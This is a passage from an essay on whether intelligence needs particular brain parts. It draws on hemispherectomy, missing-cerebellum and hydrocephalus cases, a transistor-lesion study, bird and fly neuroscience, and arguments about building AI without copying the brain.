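However, the four adults are not typical patients, because they could lie still in a scanner. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) started with 34 people whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected and had to exclude nine who couldn't complete the scans. Brain-scanning studies therefore probably overstate how well these patients usually do.

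Bisten and colleagues studied crowding, the idea that a hemisphere that takes over language has less capacity left for its usual work. They counted a patient as crowded if verbal IQ exceeded nonverbal IQ by at least ten points. Among the 22 patients who remained in the study, the crowded group typically scored about 86 on verbal tests and 65 on nonverbal ones, while the others scored about 72 and 74. The gap within the crowded group follows from the definition, but its nonverbal scores were also lower than the other group's, as one would expect if preserving language leaves less capacity for nonverbal abilities.

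A second hemisphere is less dispensable than a second kidney. Michael Granovetter, who tested how well people with only one hemisphere recognise words and faces, says in Pitt Med's *Overheard* that they score about 80 per cent on both, whichever hemisphere they have left. That is impressive for half a cortex, but worse than people with two hemispheres. Patients also have lasting weakness on one side of the body and can't see one half of the visual field. A wild primate with those disabilities would probably not live long, even if it could still reason well.

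### A brain that grew around the loss

When a child copes with one hemisphere, that hemisphere has had years to develop differently than it would have in a whole brain. In most people the left hemisphere handles most language processing, and adults who injure it often have lasting trouble with language. According to IFLScience's *People missing half their brain still recognize words and faces*, one study found that adults with left-hemisphere damage took 100 times as long to read words as healthy people.

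*Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children whose language-dominant left hemisphere was disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over three to eight years, though they remained weak at judging grammar and repeating words. The right hemisphere can therefore learn a great deal of language when the left is disconnected in childhood. The left hemisphere may still be necessary for language in an adult who learned to speak with it.

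A few people are born with only one brain hemisphere. They provide the most direct evidence of what a single hemisphere can do, because theirs was never connected to another, or was connected only for a time in the womb. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a 2013 review of such cases, concludes that one hemisphere joined to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher cognition to develop.

If compensation during development explains these outcomes, they should be better after earlier surgery. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reports that earlier research found this, but *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy* found that neither the age at which seizures began nor the age at surgery predicted how well patients did.

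Differences between diseases may hide an effect of age. In the Johns Hopkins group, patients with cortical dysplasia had surgery at 4.6 years on average and those with Rasmussen's encephalitis at 9.2, yet the dysplasia patients did far worse. Comparing all patients by age would therefore partly compare diseases. Adults may also be able to compensate for losing a hemisphere. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning man in middle age, six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres because of a stroke. The networks in his remaining hemisphere had more connections between them than usual. But doctors are more likely to write up a striking recovery than a poor one.

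There is also a limit to what the brain can lose. In hydranencephaly, a different condition, fluid replaces almost all of both hemispheres. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, call the outlook severe and describe one patient's survival to age three as notable. Children with this condition can be awake and respond to people around them, but they don't learn to speak.

### People without a cerebellum

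The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is about a tenth of the brain's mass but contains roughly 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons. If people could think normally without it, most of the brain's neurons would be unnecessary for intelligence, and step 5 would be true on a large scale.

The best-known case is a Chinese woman who went to hospital at 24 with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed that she had no cerebellum. She had not spoken clearly until she was about six or walked alone until about seven. Her gait was unsteady and her speech slurred, but she was married and had a child. When her doctors published the case in 2014, they knew of only eight other living people with the condition.

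*Small but Mighty*, a 2024 review, treats the idea that a person can be healthy without a cerebellum as a myth. Every well-studied patient had problems with movement, such as late walking, and with thinking or learning, such as delayed language, but the severity varies widely. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild impairment, though their scans looked much alike.

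That variation makes the cases hard to interpret. The mutation or bleeding that prevented the cerebellum from forming may also have harmed other tissue, so the missing cerebellum may not be the only cause of the man's severe impairment. The sample of cases is also biased in both directions. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* notes that many people with the condition die early, which leaves the milder cases to study, while someone with no obvious symptoms may never have a scan. Most patients also have small remnants of cerebellar tissue, according to NORD's *Cerebellar Agenesis* (1992).

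A person born without a cerebellum can still use language, have a family life and reason fairly well. But its absence seems to reduce intelligence as well as coordination, which suggests that it does more than control movement.

### The dispute over Lorber's patients

Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain that can press the tissue into a thin layer against the skull. In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber used the new brain scanners to examine 600 people with the condition. According to *Long-term memory*, a sympathetic account, fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them, and half of those had above-average IQs.

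Lorber's most famous case was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber estimated that the tissue between the student's fluid-filled cavities and the surface of his brain was about a millimetre thick, instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. He could not say "whether the mathematics student has a brain weighing 50 or 150 g". A normal brain weighs about 1,400 grams.

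Other specialists doubted this as soon as *Science* reported it in 1980, under the headline "Is your brain really necessary?" The neurosurgeon Kenneth Till said that scans were hard to interpret and that a skull could contain much more tissue than they seemed to show. He thought Lorber was being rather overdramatic. Lorber never published detailed measurements for the whole group, so nobody could check them.

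Some arithmetic supports the critics. A normal cerebellum and brainstem together weigh about 170 grams, more than Lorber's upper guess for the student's entire brain. A normal cortex would cover about 2,000 square centimetres if unfolded and is about 2.5 millimetres thick on average, so its volume is about 500 cubic centimetres. The inside of the skull has an area of roughly 600 square centimetres, so a one-millimetre layer lining all of it would have a volume of only 60 cubic centimetres. Pressure can't shrink brain tissue to an eighth of its volume, because the tissue is mostly water. It seems much more likely that the layer was a good deal thicker than a millimetre in places than that the student had lost most of his cortex and was still a gifted mathematician.

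The claim about the group of 60 is just as hard to accept. Half of all people have IQs above 100, so if half of the worst-affected patients did too, losing nearly the whole brain would have made no difference to the typical patient's IQ. Yet *Life without a brain*, a 2019 study of a normal-looking rat with severe hydrocephalus, notes that most reports of severe hydrocephalus in people describe disabling problems and short lives, and that high intelligence is rare.

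A better-documented but less dramatic case is a 44-year-old French civil servant described in *The Lancet* in 2007. His scans showed a hugely enlarged fluid space and a thin rim of brain. The *New Statesman* gives his IQ as 75, well below average. Milder hydrocephalus may do little harm to IQ. *Alterations in Cortical Thickness and White Matter Integrity* found that schoolchildren with mild to moderate hydrocephalus had thinner cortex in two regions than other children, but it found no difference in IQ.

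Even if Lorber was right about the student, we couldn't use the case to decide which part of the brain to leave out. Hydrocephalus thins and stretches tissue across the brain rather than removing one part, and slow stretching may preserve many cells and connections in a brain that looks almost empty on a scan.

### Removing transistors from a chip

All of these cases would be easier to interpret if we already knew how the system worked. So Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and a simulation based on their wiring diagram could run the original games.

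Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, from which a neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude that some transistors are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

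The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Each transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, and removing it makes a game fail if the game relies on that operation. Testing a different game would give a different list of essential transistors. Jonas and Kording conclude that removing transistors reveals little about how the chip computes, though they concede that it would have been more informative if they could have made the chip perform a single operation over and over.

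The 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors are directly relevant to step 5. The chip's designers wanted it to be cheap, so they had good reason to leave out useless transistors, yet nearly 45 per cent seemed unnecessary in a test with three games. Most of these are presumably there for instructions that the games didn't need in order to start. The same result from a similar test on a brain would therefore not be evidence that evolution is wasteful.

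Other methods produced patterns that were just as easy to misread. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The differences came from each transistor's position in the circuit.

Unlike the chip, a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it is noisy, and its healthy regions can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording think that most such differences should make the chip easier to analyse, so they find the poor results worrying. But damage to a brain can reveal specialised regions that have no equivalent in a chip. Someone who loses the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes goes blind, and neuroscientists have learned a great deal about vision from such cases.

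### Crows, parrots and the layered cortex

Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet of the brain with six layers of cells. Because it is so large in people, neuroscientists long assumed that advanced reasoning depended on it. Birds have no such sheet, and most of the corresponding region of their brains, the pallium, consists of clusters of cells.

Some birds nevertheless reason about as well as monkeys. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. In 2012 researchers described a captive cockatoo, Figaro, who bit long splinters off a wooden beam to rake nuts within reach, although his species wasn't known to use tools in the wild. Researchers in Cambridge let scrub jays, relatives of crows, spend some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without it. When the birds got nuts to store in the evening, they put more in the room where they had gone hungry. *The Functioning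 of a Cortex without Layers* adds number skills and causal reasoning to the list, and infers that bird and mammal brains must carry out similar operations despite their different organisation.

Bird brains are also small. A raven's weighs about 14 grams, but its pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons, roughly as many as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs about 52 grams. Neuron count may therefore matter more for these abilities than brain size or cortical layers.

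How much bird brains really differ from mammal brains depends on whether their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, already had the important circuits. If it did, crows and monkeys use the same inherited circuits, arranged differently. If it didn't, the ability to reason evolved at least twice.

Three papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this question:

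- Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared the circuits that process sensory signals in chicks, mice and geckos. Neurons in matching positions in these circuits formed in different parts of the embryo, at different times, with different genes active. They concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.
- Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. The neurons that inhibit others were mostly of the same types in all of them. The neurons that excite others had stayed similar in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged elsewhere.
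- Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. They found close matches for inhibitory neurons and mixed results for excitatory ones. The best match for one group of bird neurons was with the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Together, the papers suggest that birds and mammals built partly new circuits out of partly inherited cell types, though biologists still disagree about the details. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* argues against treating the bird region as a version of the neocortex, since the two grow from different compartments of the embryo. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* holds that the common ancestor already had the neuron types that mammals later arranged in layers. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through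 the lens of evolution* traces the basic wiring of the cortex back further, to the first vertebrates. As of September 2026, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still describes the debate as unresolved.

Crows make tools without a six-layered cortex, so toolmaking doesn't require one. This is true whether the birds inherited their neurons or evolved them independently.

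### A compass in the fly's brain

The dispute matters a great deal, however, for features that the species share. A feature found in both crows and monkeys may be necessary for intelligence, but the strength of that inference depends on how likely both would be to have the feature if it were optional.

Suppose that a feature would turn up in a fraction r of intelligent lineages if it were optional, and in all of them if it were necessary. Finding it in n lineages that evolved it independently is then

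(1/r)ⁿ

times as probable if the feature is necessary. For r = 0.5 and two independent lineages, this is 4. If the two inherited the feature from one ancestor, they count as a single case and it falls to 2. Shared constraints weaken the evidence in another way, by raising r. All animal brains consist of slow cells that use a lot of energy, so some features may be common in brains without being necessary in other systems. If r is 0.9, two independent lineages give a ratio of only 1.2.

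Fruit flies and rodents keep track of direction in similar ways, which is an example of convergence. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a ring of neurons in the middle of the fly's brain acts as a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and when the fly turns, the wiring moves the patch round the ring to match. Rats and mice also have neurons that respond to the direction of the head. These cells don't lie in a ring, but their combined activity behaves as if they did. In the 1990s, theorists proposed ring-like networks to explain the rat's cells, well before anyone saw the ring in the fly.

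The last common ancestor of flies and rats lived more than 500 million years ago, so the two compasses may well have evolved separately. But some neuroscientists think the region containing the fly's ring and a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain share an ancient origin, which would weaken the case for separate evolution.

The similarity probably comes from the problem itself. Heading is circular, since an animal that turns far enough in one direction ends up facing the way it started. Any system that tracks heading therefore needs internal states that loop in the same way, but it doesn't need a ring of cells, or any cells. A phone can add up its motion sensor's readings and start again from zero whenever the total reaches 360 degrees. In this case, convergence supports Page's conclusion about amoebae and bees, that the computation is necessary but the machinery isn't.

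### Models that leave most of the fly out

One can also test whether a detail matters by building a model without it. The fruit fly is the best subject because neuroscientists have a connectome of its brain, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map of a female's brain, published in 2024, covers 139,255 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of about 166,700 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

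Mineault points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells. A modeller has to guess, measure or fit these.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the known connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They treated each neuron as a very simple unit and trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion in videos. Although they didn't train it to match recordings from flies, its predictions agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. This is good evidence that most of the chemistry and the detailed shapes of these cells aren't needed to explain how the fly detects motion, if the wiring is right.

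Philip Shiu and colleagues used an even simpler model the same year. It gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection using only its number of synapses, whether it excites or inhibits, and a single constant for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring, without a trained model, to predict that six types of visual cell help the fly see shapes. Others will have to test that prediction with recordings.

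### Emulated flies and a worm that walks like one

Brain emulation researchers want to run a whole brain on a computer, so they have to decide whether to include each of its details. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking and grooming itself under the control of a model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) stresses that this fly can't form memories, because its experiences don't change the strength of its connections. A model can therefore omit this plasticity and still reproduce grooming, but not learning.

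Realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model has kept the right details. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports a deliberately absurd experiment in which a University of Washington team connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked like a real one, though the worm has no legs. The trained network had learned to produce the walking, and almost any wiring might have worked in place of the worm's. Mineault makes the same complaint about the many demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's connectome, including one of a fly playing a video game.

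The sphinx was trained to walk, so its walking can't show that its wiring was right. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of fly vision to detect motion, but tested it against recordings that weren't used in training. Another check is to scramble the wiring and retrain the model. If it does equally well, the wiring didn't matter to the result.

More recent work applies the stricter kind of test to movement. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* on a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented in November 2026. The team linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the fly to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Activating those neurons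 while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

These results concern a fly's vision, feeding and walking. Mineault notes that flies have very similar brains and that their wiring largely fixes what the neurons do, whereas learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more. The level of detail that is enough for a fly's eye may be too little for human reasoning.

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University takes a different approach from emulation. In the interview *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he describes reverse-engineering as isolating the algorithms in a brain that could also run on other hardware. He judges models mainly by whether the activity of their units matches the activity of large groups of neurons, and leaves out finer details such as individual neurotransmitters. He defends this level of detail on the grounds that it has worked so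 far for many kinds of intelligent behaviour, but admits that no theory requires it to. It seems right to treat any claim that a detail is dispensable as similarly provisional, based on results so far.

### Rules of inference

The table sets out what each kind of evidence establishes about the three senses of "necessary".

| Evidence | Needed in the organism? | Needed for the function? | Needed in any design? |
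|---|---|---|---|
| The ability survives the loss of a part | Undecided, since other abilities may suffer | No, in a creature that has adjusted to the loss | No |
| The ability fails after the loss | Yes, if the creature depends on the ability | Yes, in that creature, though perhaps only indirectly | Undecided |
| Separate lineages share a feature | Undecided | Undecided | Some support, which common ancestry or shared constraints reduce |
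| Another species has the ability without the feature | Undecided | Undecided in the species that have the feature | No |

An ability that seems to survive the loss of a brain region may have declined by too little for the test to show. A study of a few patients won't detect a five-point drop in IQ, for example. A child born without a region may manage without it, but an adult may still need it because the adult's other regions have not learned to do its work. To claim that healthy adults don't use a region for some ability, one would need evidence from adults soon after they lose it.

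A part can be necessary for an ability while contributing to it only indirectly. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, imagines a researcher who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with no picture all have a broken video card. The card is necessary for the picture, but knowing this doesn't explain how the computer works. Similarly, a person whose brainstem fails can't think, mostly because the brainstem keeps the rest of the brain awake and the body breathing. To show that a part contributes more directly, researchers usually look for damage to it that impairs one ability and spares others, and for damage elsewhere that does the reverse.

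A feature shared by several species is better evidence of what intelligence requires when the lineages are distant, when they evolved it separately, and when it comes from the problem being solved rather than from the biological material. Even a feature found in every known brain could be unnecessary in a machine. A difference between species is stronger evidence, because a single animal that has the ability without the feature shows that not every design needs it. But a design that has the feature may still depend on it. Taking the layers out of a human cortex would not produce a crow's pallium, just as deleting the third protein from a fungal pump doesn't restore the simpler pump.

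**Combinations.** These rules apply to one part at a time, and one can't add the results together. A person can manage after losing either hemisphere but not both, as with the kidneys.

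## Does building intelligence require the brain's parts?

Step 6 of the argument is that anyone who wants to explain or build intelligence can ignore the brain's unnecessary parts. A theorist can't leave out parts that human thought has come to depend on, but a builder may be able to. Engineers have now built machines that write, program and prove theorems, so we can test the claim about building on them as well as on crows and flies.

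### Birds, aeroplanes and brains

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, reached nearly the same conclusion as step 6 without assuming that the brain contains any waste. Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress, and was answering people who thought that powerful AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and hard to understand. He replied that evolution would have produced just such a brain even if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, could do the same things. He gave several reasons:

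- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, which is about twice what a whole human body uses at rest. It would also make the animal slower and birth more dangerous. Specialised circuits that achieve the same result in a smaller brain are well worth having.
- An animal can't gather ten times as much experience without a much longer childhood, during which it may die before it breeds. It does better if it is born with some of its behaviour.
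- Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so the search for clever refinements takes no extra effort.
- An animal with a capable but blank brain would have no particular interest in food, safety or mates. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to direct the animal towards reproduction, and little of it makes the animal more capable.

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. He argues that people in the 1890s couldn't fly mostly because their engines were too heavy for the power they produced. A sceptic could have listed many other abilities that matter to birds and that machines lacked, such as soaring for hours without flapping, steering through gusts and regrowing feathers. Kokotajlo's research assistant collected power-to-weight ratios for historical engines. The ratios rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched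 that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not in which decade. With engines a hundred times as powerful, even a crude frame with a few rotors would have flown. He thinks size and training time may matter in the same way for neural networks.

This is only one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. He would like to see a survey of other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature. Such a survey would include failures. As *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* concedes, nobody can build a butterfly-sized machine that copies itself, and a stronger engine wouldn't help.

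The more useful part of the argument is a test for claims that AI needs some property of the brain. Anyone making such a claim has to show both that powerful AI requires the property and that engineers won't soon achieve it once their networks are large enough and have trained for long enough. In the case of flight, energy efficiency failed the first condition, because aeroplanes fly despite using far more energy than birds. Control in the air met the first condition, because aeroplanes needed it, but failed the second, because the Wright brothers worked out how to achieve it.

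Kokotajlo assumes that evolved designs are efficient, which is the reverse of step 3. Both arguments still support the conclusion that a builder can do without the brain's refinements. Leaving them out loses nothing if they are waste, but if they save energy, space and experience, the builder has to supply more of all three, which a company with a data centre can do and an animal can't.

### How little the brain's complexity tells us

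We can put Kokotajlo's point as a ratio. Let C be the hypothesis that intelligence requires the brain's complexity, and S the hypothesis that a large, simple network would be enough. The complexity of real brains favours C over S by a factor of

P(complex brains, if C) / P(complex brains, if S)

If C is true, intelligent animals almost certainly have complex brains, with a probability of, say, 0.99. If S is true, Kokotajlo's reasons suggest that they would very probably have complex brains anyway, with a probability of, say, 0.95. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which would raise a 50 per cent credence in C to about 51 per cent.

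Sceptics often list features that brains have and AI lacks. Ten such features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would together raise the chance from 50 to 60 per cent if they were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because evolution's tendency to produce complicated things would explain all ten at once.

The same reasoning undermines the opposite argument, that the brain's clumsy features, such as a memory that a questioner can mislead, show that intelligence is easy to build. Those features are poor evidence for this if we would expect evolution to produce some like them whether or not machines need the brain's parts.

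Building a network that has some ability without a feature X is much better evidence about whether the ability requires X. Suppose that if X is necessary, there is a 1 per cent chance of an apparent success without it, to allow for mistakes in judging the ability. If X is unnecessary, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that engineers have succeeded without it by now. A success then favours "unnecessary" by 30 to 1, which raises the probability that X is unnecessary from 50 to 97 per cent. A failure favours "necessary" by only 0.99/0.70, or 1.4 to 1, because engineers may not have found the right design yet.

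### Simple functions with inscrutable mechanisms

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who disputed Cannell's estimates for wires, distinguishes what a brain circuit does from how it does it. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (Byrnes, 2020), he doubts that scientists will soon explain every mechanism in even the simplest worm's nervous system. A nerve cell has many side effects, and evolution can make use of any of them, as it did with the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit. Some functions might depend on mechanical stress in a membrane, or on chemicals that seem unrelated to nerve impulses.

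Byrnes argues that the useful part of what a circuit does can't be very complicated, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code to do it. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, which produces a rhythm. Neuroscientists still can't fully explain its mechanisms after decades of work, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of Python.

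He applies the same idea to glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He expects that removing them from a brain would disrupt many of its computations, because evolution will have made use of any predictable cell near a neuron. But if glial cells had never existed, he thinks circuits with the same functions would have evolved anyway. If he is right, building intelligence doesn't require glial cells.

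Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts, and chooses actions that bring rewards. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates the instincts. An instinctive response that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 would have spread, but no simple account would explain why we have it or exactly what it computes. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons. Researchers know which abilities a theory of intelligence has to explain, whereas any detail of the worm's nervous system might be a side effect or might help once in five generations.

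Two of the examples that gave Byrnes this intuition are out of date. One was the fifth Busy Beaver number, the most steps that the simplest kind of computing machine can run before stopping if it has five internal states. In 2020 nobody knew which of these machines ran forever, but in 2024 an online collaboration gave a computer-checked proof that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026.

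Losing these examples does his argument little harm, since he assumed that the Riemann hypothesis had an explanation that mathematicians had not found. But it does show that a long failure to explain something is weak evidence that it has no explanation. The first version of the proof was still too long to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A version about 200 times shorter appeared five days later, so much of the original length was unnecessary.

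The claim that people can write code for any useful function is weaker. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph and never got them to work well, because a function that is easy to name can be very hard to spell out. Engineers eventually trained networks on labelled pictures, so nobody had to write the rules. Byrnes can reply that engineers should copy the cortex's method of learning, which may be simple, rather than everything it learns. Either way, the builder doesn't need the original mechanism.

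### Slow search, economical design

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* puts numbers on how slowly evolution searches. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, its chance of spreading is about 2s, so one with a 3 per cent advantage disappears 94 per cent of the time. If it does spread, it reaches a whole population of size N in about

2 ln(N) / s

generations. For a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Before that, the mutation has to occur. If it occurs about once in a hundred generations, as Yudkowsky estimates for a population of a million, the average wait for a copy that goes on to spread is about 1,700 generations.

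Parts that depend on each other take even longer to evolve. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that have the first. While only 1 per cent of the population has the first, the second gives an average advantage of 0.05 per cent and has a 0.1 per cent chance of spreading. But a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

A crude search doesn't necessarily produce wasteful results. Trying every possibility always finds the best one, and Cherniak used this method to search for the best order of the worm's nerve clusters. A more sophisticated search can still leave waste. Engineers train neural networks by calculating, for all the connections at once, which small changes would reduce the error. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues deleted almost nine-tenths of the connections in a well-known image-recognition network trained this way,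 then retrained the rest with no loss of accuracy.

The slowness of evolution matters more for how hard it is to find a design for intelligence. If a search without foresight found one, people who can plan ahead should be able to find one faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in 2012 and discussed an objection based on observer selection. Intelligent life might evolve on one in ten planets that have life, or on one in a trillion. If there are enough planets, it will evolve somewhere in either case, and everyone who asks how likely it was will live on a planet where it did. Our existence would then tell us very little about whether evolution needed extraordinary luck.

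The objection's strength depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers dispute. It also applies less to crows, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not crows made tools. The crows' abilities are therefore evidence that reasoning is not extremely hard to evolve from the ancestor they share with us, but they don't show how much luck it took to reach that ancestor.

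### The case for copying more of the brain

Neuroscience has helped AI from the start. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern computer cited only one work, a paper on nerve cells as logical devices, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. Studies of the cat's visual cortex later inspired the networks that recognise images. But the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the method of calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) notes that the method did not come directly from neuroscience.

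Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI should borrow much more from neuroscience, an approach they called NeuroAI. They emphasised abilities that people share with other animals, such as moving through unfamiliar places and handling objects, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

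Zador had argued that animals need few examples to learn because they are born with so much brain structure in place. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. On this view, evolution's long training produced the structure that the genome builds into a brain, and a machine that starts without it needs more data to compensate.

The size of the genome limits how much information about the brain can be inherited. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. If less than 10 per cent of it is functional, that leaves under 75 megabytes for the whole body. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify each one and must instead contain rules for growing and training them. These rules are therefore small by the standards of modern software. But a short set of rules may still be very hard to find, so its size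 doesn't show that engineers can easily reinvent it or do without it.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that inborn reward signals may be important for producing intelligence. Hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity direct what a child's brain learns about. Video games provide some support for this. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to explore for a long time before scoring anything, and early learning programs made almost no progress. Programs that also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations did much better, and in 2020 one of them beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set. But the engineers supplied a simple version of curiosity without copying anything from the brain.

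Inborn drives might matter more for a machine's goals than for its abilities. In a discussion under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes says that understanding people's social instincts probably isn't necessary for building intelligent machines, but would be very helpful for giving them good goals. That fits Kokotajlo's suggestion about what most of the brain's complexity is for.

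Other researchers want to add details of nerve cells back to artificial networks. Quanta Magazine reports that imitating one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Most of a cell's behaviour may make no difference to what the brain computes, though, so this doesn't show that neurons do that much useful work. Preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University is better evidence that such details help. The team's networks learned better when their artificial neurons could fire at different rates. The team also proposes imitating neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain, so that a network could go on learning without forgetting. These results suggest that some biological details are useful, but not that intelligence requires them.

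Ramaswamy also points to the brain's low power use, about 20 watts. Byrnes replied to a similar point that a machine could be about 10,000 times less efficient than the brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Such a machine would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Low energy use therefore fails Kokotajlo's first condition for many jobs, although it matters for a robot that carries its own battery.

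### What networks do without these parts

The strongest evidence comes from large language models, which engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Most use a design called the transformer, which calculates how much each earlier word should influence the next. Transformers have no spikes, varied cell types, neuromodulators or cerebellum. According to The Transmitter, they also lack internal dynamics and can't tell time. In 2025 Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks had "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and thought that adding biological detail would help a great deal.

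Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers the hypothesis's generalisation to a larger family of functions. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Several checking programs by different authors had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. An independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

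Alpöge guided Claude for months, so a human brain was also involved. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a better test of what networks can do alone. Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but most of the results stood. Ramaswamy's remark is therefore now hard to defend, unless "as a human brain does" means by the same mechanism.

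These networks learned from text that people wrote, so brains with spikes and a cerebellum contributed to their abilities. The networks are therefore evidence about what a system needs in order to have an ability, not about what was needed for the ability to first appear. But people also learn mathematics from other people. AlphaZero learned Go only from games against itself, so its ability didn't come from human examples.

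### Where networks fall short

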